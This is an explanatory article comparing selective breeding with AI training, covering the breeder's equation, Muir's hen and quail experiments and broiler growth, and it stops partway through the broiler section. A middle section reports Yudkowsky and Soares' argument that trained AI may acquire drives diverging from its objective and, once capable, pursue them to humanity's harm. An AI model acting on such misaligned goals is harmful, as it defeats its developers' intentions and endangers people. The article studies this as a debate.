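# Unintended results of selective breeding as a comparison for AI training

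## How selection changes a population, and why it is compared with AI training

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which animals or plants reproduce in order to change some trait in their descendants. Farmers have used it to get heavier harvests, more milk and more eggs. It has also produced unintended results, including hens that attack their cage-mates, meat chickens that go lame and, on one experimental farm, foxes with changed coats. AI developers work in a similar way. They choose a score and run a procedure that repeatedly changes the system to improve that score, rather than writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. Both practices raise the question of whether people get what they want when they choose the goal and run the selection themselves.

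Biologists call selective breeding artificial selection to distinguish it from natural selection, in which some heritable variants leave more offspring than others without anyone choosing them. According to LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a chapter of an open genetics textbook, evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ in some trait, that their survival and reproduction depend on the difference, and that their offspring inherit it. Breeding has the same requirements. *Artificial Selection and Domestication* (Gregory, 2009) describes the two processes as sharing one mechanism and differing only in why one animal reproduces and another does not.

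In 1868 Darwin described a middle case, unconscious selection, in which people keep their most valued animals and destroy the rest "without any thought of altering the breed". He distinguished it from methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards "some predetermined standard". A farmer who eats the poor layers and keeps the good ones to get eggs this year will still have a different flock after twenty years, because the flock's genetics depend on which animals bred, whatever the farmer intended. The same is true for a methodical breeder, who may choose animals by a written standard while unknowingly favouring those that stay healthy in a crowded shed.

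People can even push a population away from the traits they value. Trophy hunters kill the animals they prize instead of breeding them. The National Academy of Sciences' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) describes how this hunting removes the largest and healthiest animals, so the survivors' descendants may evolve smaller bodies and earlier maturity.

Biologists disagreed from the start about whether selective breeding can teach anything about natural selection. Darwin used pigeons and crops to argue for natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the idea independently, objected in 1858 that domestic animals were "abnormal, irregular, artificial", and that what held for them would almost certainly not hold in the wild. By 1889, as Gregory recounts, Wallace had softened enough to give domestication a chapter of his own book. People now have a similar disagreement about which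 known process is close enough to AI training to learn from.

### The breeder's equation

How far a population moves in one generation depends on how much better the chosen parents are and on how much of that advantage they pass on:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the animals chosen to breed minus the average of the whole flock. The response, R, is the average of their offspring minus the same flock average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the additive effects of genes passed from parents to offspring. It ranges from 0 to 1.

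Offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage because a good record is only partly due to good genes. A hen may also lay well because she had a quiet corner and escaped illness, and her chicks don't inherit those advantages. Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* derives the result using the breeding value, the part of an animal's merit that it transmits. If a hen lays z eggs in a flock that averages μ, the best estimate of her breeding value is h²(z − μ). The average of this estimate over all the selected parents is h²S, which is also the expected gain in their offspring.

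Egg production is a good example, partly because its heritability can be so low. *Genome-wide association analysis of egg production performance in chickens across the whole laying period* covers 1,063 hens that laid an average of 368 eggs each by 80 weeks of age. The heritability of that total was 0.09. Suppose a breeder keeps the hens that averaged 398 eggs and, for the moment, that the cocks carry an equal advantage. Then S is 30, R is 0.09 × 30 = 2.7, and the next generation should average a little under 371 eggs, retaining less than a tenth of the parents' advantage.

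Cocks lay no eggs, so they can't be selected by their own laying. If the breeder chooses them at random, the response halves, to 1.35 eggs, because half of each chick's genes come from an unselected parent. Walsh and Lynch discuss the same problem in breeding for milk. One solution they give is to breed from the brothers of the best females, though they add that in practice breeders combine information from all of an animal's relatives.

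A breeder might also select on something easier than the full record. In the same flock, the number of eggs laid up to 23 weeks of age had a heritability of 0.53. Parents only five eggs ahead on that short record would pass on 0.53 × 5 = 2.65 early eggs, nearly as large a gain as from parents thirty eggs ahead on the full record, and the breeder would know which birds to keep more than a year sooner. The count at 23 weeks is a selection criterion, the thing the breeder measures and acts on, but the breeder wants more eggs over the whole laying life. It is uncertain how well the early count represents lifetime laying. *Identification of Promising Mutants Associated with Egg Production Traits Revealed by Genome-Wide Association Study* reported genetic correlations between the earliest egg count and the later ones of 0.48 to 0.86 when estimated from pedigrees, but only 0.12 to 0.33 when estimated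 from DNA markers. If the lower figures are right, a breeder selecting on early eggs would mostly improve early eggs.

Small responses to selection add up over generations. Plant breeders in Illinois have selected maize for oil content for more than a century, each time sowing seed from the plants with the most oil. In 1897 the population averaged 4.78% oil, the 24 plants they chose averaged 5.2%, and the offspring averaged 5.1%. The offspring kept 0.32 points of their parents' 0.42-point advantage, a realised heritability of about 0.76. The high-oil line rose from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004, which LibreTexts describes as well beyond the range of the original population. Repeated selection can therefore produce a population unlike any that breeders have experience with.

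However, the equation predicts the response for only one generation. Prolonged selection changes the gene frequencies on which heritability depends, and Walsh and Lynch treat the long run as much harder to predict. Breeders also do not fully control how many offspring each parent leaves. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example in which a trait has a mean of 30 and a heritability of 0.3, and a breeder picks five parents averaging 37. The expected response is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. But the most extreme parent, at 45, leaves one offspring, while the two closest to the mean, at 32 and 33, leave five each. Weighting the parents by their number of offspring reduces their average advantage over the population to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.41. In this example, natural selection continues within the breeding programme and partly offsets the breeder's selection.

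### Changes in traits that nobody selected

The breeder's equation follows one trait. An animal has thousands, and many of them share genes.

The equation cannot simply be applied again to each of the other traits. Walsh's lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits* (2023) show why. Suppose one trait has a heritability of 0.5 and a second has a heritability of 0.3. A breeder selects on the first, choosing parents 10 units above average, and expects a response of 5. The same parents turn out to be 5 units above average in the second trait. Applying the equation would give an improvement of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, but the second trait might rise, fall or stay the same. Perhaps the parents did well on both traits because they had better feed, in which case their offspring will not inherit the advantage in the second. The second trait will change in the offspring only if the genes that raise the first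 also tend to raise or lower the second.

The genetic correlation, r(G), measures that tendency. It runs from −1, where whatever is genetically good for one trait is bad for the other, through 0 to +1. A change in a trait nobody selected, caused by selection on a genetically correlated one, is a correlated response:

CR = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r(G) × σ(Y)

- X is the trait under selection, and Y is the other trait, whose change the formula predicts.
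- i is the selection intensity: the selection differential for X divided by the standard deviation of X. Breeding from the top 5% of a normally distributed population gives an intensity of 2.06, and breeding from the top quarter gives 1.27.
- h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- r(G) is the genetic correlation between X and Y.
- σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y, in whatever units Y has.

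Take the flock from before, with egg number as X. The parents' advantage of 30 eggs, divided by a standard deviation of 47.8, gives an intensity of 0.63, and h(X) is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. Let Y be egg weight. *Genetic parameters, reciprocal cross differences, and age-related heterosis of egg-laying performance in chickens* supplies figures from a different population: at 40 weeks of age, egg weight had a heritability of 0.62, so h(Y) is 0.79, and a standard deviation of 4.0 grams. The genetic correlation here is an assumption, −0.3, which happens to be the value that ICBF (2015), the Irish cattle breeding body, gives for milk yield and the percentage of fat in the milk. Then

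CR = 0.63 × 0.3 × 0.79 × (−0.3) × 4.0 = −0.18 grams.

Each generation, the hens lay 2.7 more eggs each, and the eggs become about a fifth of a gram lighter, a change too small for a farmer to notice. After ten generations, if all the quantities held steady, each hen would lay 27 more eggs, and each egg would weigh nearly two grams less, even though the breeder never selected for egg weight. Selecting harder would not help, because the direct and correlated responses are both proportional to the selection intensity, i, so doubling i would double both the gain in egg number and the loss in egg weight.

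Genetic correlations have two sources. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both traits. In linkage, separate genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together. The University of New England's *Genetic Correlation*, a lecture for students of animal breeding, lists some examples in livestock: faster-growing animals tend to be fatter, and sheep with finer fleeces yield less wool.

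It matters to a breeder whether a correlation comes from linkage or pleiotropy. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, which breaks up combinations of neighbouring genes over the generations. Correlations caused by linkage therefore fade with time, as Walsh notes. Those caused by pleiotropy do not fade this way, because the same gene affects both traits. Even so, a correlation of −0.3 is far enough from −1 that some animals carry good genes for both traits. A breeder who measures both traits can find these animals, but the breeder in the egg example measured only one.

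Forecasts that treat correlated traits separately can be badly wrong. Walsh works through an example with oil content, protein content and yield, in which the selected parents are 10 units below average for oil, 10 above for protein and 100 above for yield. Applied to each trait separately, the breeder's equation predicts changes of −4.5, +2.7 and +35.3. Including the genetic correlations changes the predictions to −13.6, +12.3 and +65.1. Selection in this example acted directly against protein, but protein rose anyway because it was correlated with the other traits. Anyone inferring the target of selection from these changes would have wrongly concluded that selection favored higher protein.

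### How developers train an AI system

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, an enormous calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

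Training starts with predicting text. Developers collect a vast amount of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The training objective is the score that training raises or lowers. Here it measures error, and it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 2.30 if that probability was 0.1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1.

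Gradient descent is the method that brings the error down. For every weight w it works out the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the error L would rise if that one weight were slightly larger, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training then repeats the adjustment with another batch of text. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe this procedure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress how much information it can absorb, since each batch yields a separate correction for each of billions or trillions of weights. No developer decides what a particular weight is for. Developers can watch the error fall, but so far researchers can only partly explain what arrangement inside the network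 made it fall.

A network trained only to predict text will continue a vicious letter as readily as a kind one. To turn it into an assistant, developers next use reinforcement learning. The network attempts tasks, and each attempt is scored by human raters, by a second network trained to imitate the raters, or by an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers often add a penalty for outputs to which the original text-predicting network would have assigned a very low probability. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, finds this penalty reassuring because it means that reinforcement mostly steers abilities that came from human writing.

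People choose the text, the tasks and the scoring rule, and training adjusts the weights according to the score. A developer who wants honest answers can reward only the answers that raters or checks mark as honest. The poultry breeder has the same problem with the 23-week egg count.

### The argument from natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that this kind of gap will be fatal. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the thesis of their book is that humans would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. In the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argue from human evolution.

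Natural selection shaped human ancestors by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Other traits mattered only insofar as they affected that number. Yet the people who resulted do not aim to maximize it. They want food, sex, affection, the respect of their friends and the welfare of their children, all of which tended to go along with leaving descendants under ancestral conditions. People later became clever enough to get what they wanted without reproducing, and they invented contraception. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay by Yudkowsky, describes the creature one might have expected instead, which would care only about fitness, have sex only to reproduce, and have no use for birth control.

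Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. Training rewards a network for performing well on the training objective, but the network may develop drives that only accompanied good performance during training. Engineers would find it hard to predict which drives those would be. The difference between these drives and the objective might never show during training, but it would cause trouble under distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. A very capable AI would meet situations and have options that no training environment had offered it. It would then be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue something other than what its developers intended. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarizes the claim as the idea that knowing a mind was produced by selection or training tells us little about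 what it will want outside the conditions that produced it.

Many people want children, but Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, published before the book, that this does not show that human desires closely match genetic success. Parents, he says, would hardly stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes. In his view, that love is separate from the genetic success it used to track, and the two diverge further as life becomes less like the ancestral savanna. He expects a powerful AI to magnify any such mismatch, because two aims that roughly agree in ordinary circumstances can require very different actions when an AI pursues one of them to the extreme. The AI would not need to be hostile to people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described the danger as indifference, since an AI that cares nothing for humans and uses the world's resources for its own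 ends tends to kill them as a side effect.

The evolutionary story is only part of the chapter's case. The book also argues that some mismatches would stay hidden until an AI became much more capable or began building other AIs, so engineers could not find and fix them all beforehand. Without those claims, the example of contraception would show that training can miss its target but leave open whether developers could notice and correct the error.

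Several critics accept what the chapter says about evolution but doubt that evolution is the right comparison for AI training. Nobody oversaw natural selection, inspecting early humans and removing those whose desires looked likely to lead to contraception. In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist points instead to selective breeding, which people do control, and cites loyal dogs and meaty livestock as proof that it basically works. The pessimist answers with hens that turned aggressive when breeders selected the best layers in the coop. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has asked how well breeding for friendliness would work in minds more capable than their breeders.

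*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an online essay written in response to the book, states the proposal most fully. According to the essay, training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders arrange the conditions in which their animals live and decide which behaviour counts, much as developers pick the training text and design the rewards. If breeding is the closer comparison, the relevant evidence is the record of what happened when people knew which trait they wanted and chose the parents themselves.

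## Hens selected for egg yield

The aggressive hens that the pessimist mentions in *The Standard Analogy* come from the work of William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University. They are famous mostly because the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson has long used Muir's results as a parable about human societies. Wilson retells the story in his introduction to *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), ProSocial World's interview with Muir.

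According to Wilson, Muir kept hens nine to a cage and ran two breeding experiments in parallel. In one, he bred from the most productive hen in each cage. After several generations, the birds were so violent that six of the nine hens in one cage had died in the fighting, and a photograph shows the other three badly plucked. Egg output fell sharply. In the other experiment, Muir bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, and output rose by 160%.

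Parts of this are correct, but the papers Muir and his colleagues published in 1996 describe a different comparison, which affects what the hens are evidence for.

### The published experiment

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorn chickens. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on its joint performance. Breeders call this group selection. For comparison, he kept an unselected line with about the same number of breeding birds, housed one to a cage.

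| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, mortality among selected hens living with their sisters was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone.

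The 160% in the popular story is almost certainly the rise from 91 eggs per hen to 237. That count divides the eggs by the number of hens put into the cages, including those that later died, so it reflects both longer lives and faster laying. If the hens of generation 2 had kept their old rate of laying but lived as long as their descendants, they would have laid about 181 eggs each. If they had laid at the new rate but died as early as before, they would have laid about 115. Most of the increase therefore came from hens living longer, though someone who hears that egg production rose 160% will probably imagine hens that lay far more eggs a week.

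Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept improving by about 4% a generation.

Hens of generation 2 and generation 6 lived in different years, though, and deaths from pecking depend heavily on crowding, light and climate. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) mentions a 20% difference in survival between hens of the same generation kept at two locations. Muir's control hens lived alone, so they could not show whether conditions in the shared cages had improved over those years.

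A comparison after seven generations removes most of that doubt. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper, compared the group-selected line with an unselected line from the same ancestors and with a commercial strain. All the birds had intact beaks, and they lived either alone or twelve to a cage. As young adults, the three stocks behaved alike when they lived alone. In the cages of twelve, the commercial hens threatened and attacked one another most, the unselected hens less, and the group-selected hens least. The group-selected hens also had the best plumage, according to Ellen and colleagues, and weighed about the same as the others. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007) gives mortality at 58 weeks of age as 20% for the group-selected hens, 54% for the unselected hens and 89% for the commercial hens.

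*Selection for Reduction of Beak-Inflicted Injuries Among Caged Hens* reports a similarly fast response in an experiment that measured injuries directly. The breeders kept the hens of each sire family six to a cage and selected families by how many days their hens went without a wound from another bird's beak. After two generations, selected hens averaged 164.8 uninjured days between 16 and 40 weeks of age, compared with 155.3 for unselected hens.

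### Where the violent birds came from

None of the three stocks that Craig and Muir compared matches Wilson's first experiment. Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) also used a selected, a control and a commercial line when they exposed hens to heat and cold for another paper in the series. The review by Ellen and colleagues, which Muir co-wrote, describes the hen experiment at some length but does not mention any line bred from the best individual layers.

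The commercial birds were the most violent in the comparison. In the interview, Muir says that he used a poultry company's birds to demonstrate his results, and that the company was outraged because he had kept them in full light without trimming their beaks. He also says that layer companies had moved their test birds into single cages to get individual records, because nobody can tell which hen in a shared cage laid a given egg. Anyone trying to pick the best layer out of a cage of nine would have had the same problem.

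An individually selected line may have existed, even though the abstracts of the 1996 papers don't mention it. In the introduction to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write that the earlier work had compared individual with group selection "starting with the same base population", and that the individually selected hens laid less and had higher mortality. Muir also did not dispute Wilson's account when Wilson put it to him. If there was no such line, the hens in the photograph were probably commercial birds.

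If the aggressive hens were from a commercial strain, they are weaker evidence about individual selection than the story suggests. That strain had different ancestors and its breeders had different goals, so its aggression could have had several causes. The comparison between the selected and unselected lines is cleaner because both came from one randomly bred population of White Leghorns (Kuo, Craig and Muir, 1991, *Selection and beak-trimming effects on behavior, cannibalism, and short-term production traits*). It shows that choosing whole families reduced fighting, but it can't show that choosing the best layers increases it.

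### How choosing the best layers can lower the average

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect trouble. The breeder's equation treats a hen's egg yield as the result of her own genes and her surroundings, but in a shared cage her surroundings include other hens, whose genes can also affect her yield. The effect of one animal's genes on its companions' performance is called a social genetic effect.

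*Associative Effects*, another chapter of Walsh and Lynch's textbook, illustrates the problem with four unrelated animals from a population that averages 20. The highest-scoring animal scores 33 because its own genes raise it 9 above the average and its companions' genes add another 4. But its genes also lower the score of each of its three companions by 4, so their net effect on the group is 9 − 12 = −3. The offspring of the two highest-scoring animals are expected to average 19.5, compared with 20.5 for the offspring of the two lowest-scoring animals.

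For groups of n unrelated animals, the expected response to choosing the best individuals is

R = i × [σ²(D) + (n − 1) × σ(DS)] / σ(P)

- i is the selection intensity, as before.
- D is the direct effect of an animal's genes, the one on its own record, and σ²(D) is the variance of D.
- S is the social effect of the same animal's genes on the record of each companion.
- σ(DS) is the covariance of D and S. It is negative if the animals whose genes do most for themselves tend to do most harm to others.
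- σ(P) is the standard deviation of the records.

The formula comes from asking what a breeder can learn from a record about an animal's total breeding value, D + (n − 1)S, where D is the animal's genetic effect on itself and S is its genetic effect on each of its n − 1 companions. The animal's own record includes its D, but its S appears only in its companions' records. If the companions are unrelated to it, their effects on its record carry no information about its genes, so the breeder changes S only to the extent that S is correlated with D. Griffing worked this out in 1967 for animals living in pairs. Piter Bijma, Muir and others extended it in 2007 to groups of any size and any degree of kinship.

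Suppose that hens live nine to a cage, that σ²(D) is 100 and that σ(DS) is −15. The sum in brackets is 100 + 8 × (−15) = −20, which is negative, so breeding from the best layers lowers the average. To express the change in eggs, suppose also that σ(P) is 20, that the breeder keeps the best quarter of the hens, for an intensity of 1.27, and that the cocks again carry an equal advantage. Compared with the previous generation, each daughter's own genes add 6.35 eggs to her yield, but each of her eight companions reduces it by 0.95 of an egg, or 7.62 in all, so she lays 1.27 fewer.

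The number of hens in a cage can decide whether selection works. With the same genes and seven hens to a cage, the sum is 100 − 90 = 10, and selection works slowly. With eight hens, the sum is −5, and it fails. This assumes that a hen harms each companion equally whatever the size of the group, which won't always be true. An animal that eats more than its share of a fixed ration takes the same total from its companions however many there are, so each loses less in a larger group.

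Testing hens in single cages, as the layer companies did, does not remove the problem. If the genes that make a hen lay well alone also serve her best in company, the sum in brackets does not change. A hen in a single cage has no other hens to bully, but selection can still favour aggression if the genes for heavy laying also make hens aggressive, and the breeder will not see it until the birds share a cage. Muir told Wilson that companies testing in single cages made little progress, and he blamed the difference between the cages where they selected the birds and the cages where farmers kept them.

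Choosing whole cages avoids this, because a cage's total includes the harm its members do to each other. The response then depends on the variance of the total breeding value:

σ²(T) = σ²(D) + 2(n − 1) × σ(DS) + (n − 1)² × σ²(S)

A variance cannot be negative, so the expected response can't be either. Kinship also helps. If a hen shares a cage with her half-sisters, a hen with aggressive genes will tend to have aggressive companions, and her own record suffers for the genes she carries. To put numbers on this, let σ²(S) be 9 in the example above and let the remaining variation, 228, have nothing to do with genes. Then the formulas in *Associative Effects* give these changes in eggs per hen after one generation:

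| What the breeder keeps | Cage-mates unrelated | Cage-mates half-sisters |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of the hens | −1.3 | +5.5 |
| Best quarter of the cages | +7.2 | +14.1 |

Muir selected groups of related hens. Popular accounts usually credit group selection alone and leave out the kinship. The blog post *Productive chickens* (2013) criticizes this omission and quotes the researchers to show that they had thought of their method as kin selection, which works through effects on relatives. Muir and Craig (1998) also call it kin selection in *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection*. *Associative Effects* treats much of the dispute over the two labels as misplaced, since the same equations cover both.

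The theory also explains why the hens improved so quickly. In the first generations they improved by more than the selected parents' advantage over the flock, which implies a realised heritability above 1. Muir recalls that an audience at a European university took this as proof that he didn't understand heritability, which by definition cannot exceed 1. But the variance of the total breeding value can exceed the variance of the records. In the example it is 100 − 240 + 576 = 436, while the variance of the records is 400, because a hen's genes mostly affect the records of other hens.

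The invented numbers were chosen to give a reversal, but real flocks vary. Ellen and colleagues used published estimates to calculate the expected response in survival for two kinds of laying hen. For crossbred hens, the kind that farmers keep, choosing the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated birds should shorten life by 8.1 days per unit of selection intensity. Choosing whole cages should lengthen it by 10.5 days, or by 17.5 if the cage-mates are half-sisters. For purebred hens, the covariance between direct and social effects was slightly positive, and the two methods should work about equally well, lengthening life by 9.7 days when choosing individuals and 9.6 when choosing cages. A breeder who knows the theory still needs measurements from a particular flock to tell which case applies to it.

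### The quail experiments

Muir later tested the theory on Japanese quail, which breed faster than hens and also fight and eat each other. In an experiment published in 2005, he kept the birds sixteen to a cage and selected for weight at about six weeks of age. He chose the parents of one line by their estimated direct effects alone, as conventional breeders do, and the parents of the other by their total breeding values. Ellen and colleagues report that after six generations the second line was significantly heavier and its mortality was slightly lower. In the conventional line, mortality rose and weight fell by an amount that could have been due to chance. Because Muir used both methods on the same stock, this is a more direct test than any in the 1996 hen papers.

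His first estimates for the quail had predicted a strong reversal. With σ²(D) at 33.7 and σ(DS) at −5.5, the sum in brackets is 33.7 + 15 × (−5.5) = −48.8. Muir and colleagues later concluded that these estimates were biased, because birds in the same cage also affect each other in non-genetic ways. They took the size of the correction from another study and revised the estimates to 24.6 and −1.2. The sum is then +6.6, which predicts almost no change.

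In the 2013 experiment, Muir and colleagues selected two lines of birds for weight at 43 days and varied only how they grouped the birds in cages. They used the same standard method for both lines, best linear unbiased prediction, which estimates an animal's breeding value from its own record and those of its relatives. Each cage in one line held sixteen birds from the same sire family, while no two birds in a cage in the other line came from the same sire family. The researchers did not trim beaks, and they recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before weighing day, usually from fighting or cannibalism.

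The birds housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per "mini-generation" (a fifth of a full generation), with a standard error of 0.31. The birds housed with strangers gained 0.13 grams, with a standard error of 0.40. Over the experiment's eighteen mini-generations, the total gains were roughly 23 grams and 2 grams. Mortality in the second half was 6.6% among relatives and 8.5% among strangers. A bad batch of vitamins made weights drop sharply in the sixth mini-generation, but both lines ate it, so they could still be compared with each other. The hens of generations 2 and 6 had no second line kept under the same conditions to compare them with.

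Choosing the best individuals from cages of strangers achieved almost nothing in these quail, but it did not cause the collapse Wilson describes. Outright reversals are harder to establish. *Associative Effects* describes an experiment on thale cress, a small weed, in which breeding from the plants with the most leaf area gave offspring with less. Ellen and colleagues summarise the same experiment as showing no response. A breeder who ignores social effects under these conditions can reasonably expect little or no gain, and risks a decline if the covariance is strongly negative.

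### Yudkowsky's warning and two objections

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky presents the hens as a warning to anyone who wants to make evolution work for them. His version is closer than Wilson's to the 1996 papers. He writes that commercial breeding had raised egg production, but that the hens needed clipped beaks or individual cages to keep them from pecking each other to death. He compares the breeders with the managers of Enron, the energy company that fired the lowest-rated tenth of its staff each year and gave the top performers huge bonuses.

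His more general point is that there is no single force called evolution that people can use. They can only set up a particular selection process, and the results depend on exactly how they do it. The hens support this well, because a breeder can count eggs per hen or eggs per cage, and the two counts can favour different birds. The problem also had a fairly simple remedy once someone had diagnosed it, and the remedy produced most of its effect in three generations.

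*Group-Selection for 'Goodness'?* (Aarssen, 2008), a plant ecologist's commentary on Wilson's book, objects that selecting the best cages produced submissive hens rather than cooperative ones. Aarssen imagines "strong-pluckers", which fight for the best of the food, and "crumb-collectors", which put up with the bullying, stay out of the way and lay a few eggs on what is left. Nine strong-pluckers in a cage destroy each other, while a cage with one or two of them and many crumb-collectors uses up all the food and produces a high total of eggs. Selecting the best cages would then have filled the flock with birds that tolerate abuse. Many plant communities have a similar structure, with a few large plants above many small, suppressed ones.

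Aarssen offered no new data and took Wilson's account of the two breeding methods as given. Some of the evidence fits his explanation poorly. When Craig and Muir put birds in pairs, hens from the selected and unselected lines did equally well, and selected males were more aggressive and more often dominant than unselected males. These results are unexpected for a line bred for meekness. Aarssen's explanation also implies that each crumb-collector lays few eggs, but Muir's hens laid more per day as the generations passed.

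Caged hens may attack each other less for reasons other than cooperation. In a later Dutch experiment, Ellen and colleagues selected hens for the survival of their caged relatives. The resulting birds were less fearful and less stressed by handling, so they may simply have been calmer. Group selection could also have favoured birds that are hard to injure, since deaths from cannibalism depend on the victim's genes as well as the attacker's.

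An anecdote about pigs supports Aarssen's worry. Muir says that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection with great success until new owners bought it. The new owners discarded the lines as "a bunch of pacifists", because ordinary pigs beat them up whenever farmers mixed the two. The breeders had tested the pigs only among others like themselves, where they did well.

The second objection is that the hens are a special case. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that breeders of cows, apples and wheat typically ignore social effects, or treat them as noise to remove, and that yields still rise every year. Yudkowsky notes in the essay that milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and had since doubled again. Ellen and colleagues also credit conventional selection with large gains in the growth of pigs and meat chickens and in the number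 of eggs that hens lay.

Choosing the best individuals backfires only when direct and social effects have a strongly negative covariance. Ellen and colleagues found no consistent pattern in this covariance across species, which is evidence against the view that such selection usually backfires. In mink, the correlation between the two effects for bite marks was +0.90, so the animals that bit others most were also bitten most, and selecting against bite marks should reduce both biting and being bitten. For growth in pigs, the estimates were mostly close to zero.

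However, steady gains in yield are weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Social effects added to the heritable variation in most of the populations that Ellen and colleagues reviewed, often substantially, so conventional breeders may have been making less progress than they could have. Nobody knows how large these effects are in dairy cattle and meat chickens, because farmers usually keep them in one big group, where the standard methods can't separate direct from social effects. Beak trimming had also limited the damage in laying hens without making them less aggressive. The commercial strain did most of its killing when Muir's group kept the hens in shared cages with intact beaks, conditions its owners had never intended for it.

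### How breeders test laying hens now

At least one layer company used a form of group selection before learning why it worked. According to Muir, the company's breeders housed half-sisters together and selected by family. They were copying maize breeders, who judge a whole row of related plants because a row's average is steadier than a single plant's yield. The company later nearly switched to single cages to use newer statistical methods, and Muir warned it not to. By 2016, he said, it had become the largest egg producer in the United States, and most poultry breeders were using some form of selection that gave weight to the group.

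Cocks lay no eggs, so breeders usually house each cock's daughters together in small groups and judge him by the groups' records. Because the cage-mates are sisters, his estimated breeding value includes their effects on each other, even if the breeder never calculates a social effect. Companies combine this method with other measurements. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* describes a commercial programme that records laying and mortality in both single and group cages, records feather condition in the group cages, and collects further data under practical farm conditions.

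Progress against pecking was slower in a commercial breeding programme than in Muir's laboratory. Ellen and colleagues ran their Dutch experiment inside such a programme for six generations, keeping the breeding candidates in single cages and their sisters in groups with intact beaks. In the three generations where they also bred a low-survival line, the high-survival hens outlived the low-survival hens by 26 to 29 days. Compared with an unselected control, the high-survival hens lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth, and 19 days longer in the sixth. Selection was weak because the researchers had to mate most birds before they knew how long the birds' relatives would live.

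Results from small cages may also not apply to the larger flocks that are replacing them. Feather pecking and cannibalism are worse in large groups, and as of Ellen and colleagues' 2014 review, nobody had tried to breed for better social effects in them. Muir told Wilson that moving hens from cages to open floor pens had greatly increased deaths, because the birds had territory to fight over and nowhere to get away from each other. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that breeding companies now place groups of each cock's offspring on several farms with different housing. Some families perform much the same on every farm, while others do well in one kind of housing and badly in another.

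## Meat chickens selected for fast growth

In meat chickens (broilers), the unwanted effects of selection appear mainly in the bird's own body, whereas an aggressive laying hen mostly harms her cage-mates.

In the 1940s, Americans ate chickens of the same breeds that laid their eggs, and these birds had little meat. McKenna describes in *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow* how a small Delaware town held a parade in 1948 to celebrate the results of a national contest to breed a better meat chicken. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, breeders then crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial broiler hybrids.

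Researchers at the University of Alberta measured how much breeding had changed meat chickens by 2005. They had two strains that nobody had selectively bred for decades, one typical of meat chickens in 1957 and the other of those in 1978. They raised 180 chicks of each strain alongside 180 chicks of the Ross 308, a commercial broiler of 2005. All the birds lived in the same kind of pen and could eat as much of the same modern feed as they liked.

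| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight at 56 days | 905 g | 1,808 g | 4,202 g |
| Feed eaten per gram of weight gained, to 42 days | 2.88 g | 1.90 g | 1.67 g |
| Feed eaten per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28.2 g | 17.0 g | 9.4 g |

The birds had the same feed and housing, so these differences are genetic. The feed suited the 2005 strain best, and the 1957 birds wasted a lot of theirs, which makes them look less efficient than they were. But other comparisons support the same conclusion. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, attribute 85 to 90% of the increase in broilers' body weight to selection. Selection therefore produced what breeders wanted, which was chickens that turned feed into meat quickly.

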